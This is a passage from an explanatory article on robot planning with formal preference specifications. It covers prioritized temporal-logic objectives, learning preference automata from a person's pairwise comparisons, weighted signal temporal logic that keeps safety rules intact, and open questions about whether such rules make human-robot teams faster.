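| 7% | 81% | 12% | 1% |
| 20% | 36% | 43% | 1% |
| 24% | 1% | 74% | 1% |

The robot has to follow one of these policies, and the weights determine which. The weights also turn Bob's partial ranking back into a single score. A run earns 1 point for "tulips first" and nothing for "little done", and the weights set the points for the other two outcomes. For the third policy, "others first" earned 0.22 and "only tulips" 0.35. A robot that plans with one set of weights therefore compares outcomes that Bob declined to compare.

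Equal weights also assume something about Bob's preferences. They give "others first" and "only tulips" the same score, as though he were indifferent between them. When the robot's movements were reliable, equal weights in the weak order led to "only tulips" 70% of the time and "others first" 5% of the time. When each move went the intended way only 70% of the time, "only tulips" fell to 12% and "others first" rose to 82%. The planner made this switch because the flowers had become harder to reach in time, though Bob might have strong feelings about it.

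The partial ranking is still useful because the robot can discard every policy that ranks below another without asking Bob anything. It could then show him a few of the remaining policies with their probabilities and let him choose. He may find the choice difficult, but he would know from the probabilities what he was giving up.

Some formal specifications don't allow outcomes to be incomparable. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) describes a language in which a person can write "A, or if that isn't possible, B". The software gives each run a dissatisfaction score, which for this formula is 1/3 for A, 2/3 for B and 1 for neither, and the planner minimises the average. An even chance of A or nothing averages 2/3, so the planner ranks it equal to a guaranteed B. The equal spacing of the scores therefore determines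 how much risk the robot takes, although the person gave only an order of preference.

### Learning the automaton from comparisons

Bob might not be able to write his preferences as formulas. *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) shows how software can learn the whole automaton by asking him to compare pairs of event sequences, such as "tulips, then orchids" and "daisies, then tulips". He can prefer one, call them equally good or say that they are incomparable. Most methods based on comparisons don't allow that last answer.

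The software groups sequences that he calls equally good and uses his other answers to rank the groups. It then arranges the sequences in a tree, where those that begin the same way share a branch. Each point on the tree starts as a separate state. The software tries to merge states, but rejects any merger that would put two sequences with different ranks in the same state.

For example, stopping after daisies and stopping after orchids are equally bad for Bob, so the software might try to merge those two states. But if the robot then pollinates orchids, the first sequence becomes "others first" while the second still contains only orchids. These have different ranks, so the software keeps the states separate. By testing mergers this way, it can work out what the robot needs to remember without anyone listing features in advance, although someone still has to choose which events to record.

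Rahmani and Fu prove that deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits a set of answers is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They also prove that their own method quickly finds the smallest correct automaton if the answers are *characteristic*. This requires the sequences to cover every state of the true automaton and every move between states, and the answers to distinguish states that differ and show how the sequences in the sample rank. Nobody can check these conditions without knowing the true automaton, so a designer can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

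The researchers tested the method on Bob's garden with random sequences. The table shows how many of ten attempts found the correct automaton.

| Number of sequences | Each compared with a third of the others | Each compared with half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

The computation took at most about 40 seconds, but collecting the comparisons from a person would take far longer. Comparing each of 200 sequences with half of the others requires about 10,000 comparisons, even if each one counts for both sequences. At 5 seconds per comparison, Bob would need almost 14 hours for an automaton with only six states. Rahmani and Fu suggest that future software could choose its questions so that it needs fewer of them.

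No people took part, and the computer that supplied the answers never made a mistake. The method treats every answer as certain. If Bob accidentally said that "only tulips" and "only daisies" were equally good, the software would treat them, and every sequence he had called equal to either, as equally good. A person who answers thousands of questions will make some mistakes, so the method isn't yet suitable for real users.

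### Learning preferences without giving up safety rules

A robot can also keep its requirements fixed and learn only how much each one matters. Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues have worked on learning preferences while guaranteeing that safety rules are followed. *Weighted signal temporal logic* makes this possible by letting a designer attach weights to the parts of a formula.

As a simplified example, suppose the arm must stay at least 30 centimetres from the worker and deliver each part within 40 seconds. The software measures the margin on each requirement as a fraction of its limit. An arm that stays 36 centimetres away has a margin of 0.2 on distance, and one that takes 20 seconds has a margin of 0.5 on time. The software then divides each margin by that requirement's importance and uses the lower result as the plan's score.

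| Plan | Margin on distance | Margin on time | Score if both matter equally | Score if distance matters three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Wide | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Too close | −0.2 | 0.75 | −0.2 | −0.07 |

Learning that distance matters more to this worker changes the robot's choice from the direct plan to the wide one. But the plan that comes too close has a negative score whatever the importance, because dividing a negative number by a positive one gives a negative number. If the planner rejects every plan with a negative score, mistakes in what it learns can't make the arm break the rule, though they can make it slow or annoying.

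A weighted sum gives no such protection, since saving enough time can outweigh moving any amount closer to the worker. But the protection depends on accurate measurements of the worker's position. It also covers only the rules that someone wrote down, so a rule about distance won't stop the arm from pointing a screwdriver at her.

### Who writes the rules, and who can read them?

With a formal specification, software can test a plan against each formula before the arm moves, and afterwards report which formula a run broke. If the worker complains about waiting, the robot could tell her that it was following the rule "no socket until the switch is on", and she could delete the rule. If the robot could give her only two learned scores, such as 86 and 91, she would have no rule to delete. Narcomey and colleagues also expect planning to make robots easier to explain, but they didn't test any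 explanations on people.

These benefits depend on the formula matching what the person meant. A run that fits the socket first satisfies "eventually the switch and eventually the socket", even though the wording seems to put the switch first. Rahmani and colleagues suggest, as future work, a conversational interface that would translate ordinary speech into formulas. Someone who can't read the formula can't check the translation directly, but she could look at a few runs that it allows and a few that it forbids.

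People also write precise rules that they turn out not to want, as nearly everyone in Wilde and colleagues' factory study did.

Planning may require too much computation as the list of rules grows. Running ten four-state automata together gives up to 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, although many may never occur. The planner also has to multiply the combinations that do occur by the states of the workplace. In the garden, the other agent was a bird that moved at random. A worker at a bench is harder to model because the worker reacts to the robot.

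### Does a specification make the team faster?

No one worked with a robot in the experiments on soft constraints, the garden robot or learned automata, so they don't show that a formal specification makes a human-robot team faster. Narcomey and colleagues measured how well software predicted simulated users' preferences, Rahmani and colleagues measured the probability of each outcome, and Rahmani and Fu measured whether their method found the right automaton.

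A specification could plausibly save teaching time. A worker can say "switch before socket" in a couple of seconds, while watching and comparing several pairs of plans would take her much longer.

But a rule can waste time when something unexpected happens. Suppose the switches arrive five minutes late. If "no socket until the switch is on" is a hard constraint, the robot brings nothing and the worker waits. If it is a soft constraint, the robot can bring the socket and let her decide whether to fit it.

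To find out which effect is larger, researchers could give two groups of workers ten minutes each to teach a robot, one by stating rules and the other by comparing plans. They could then time both groups on the same jobs, including some in which a part arrives late.
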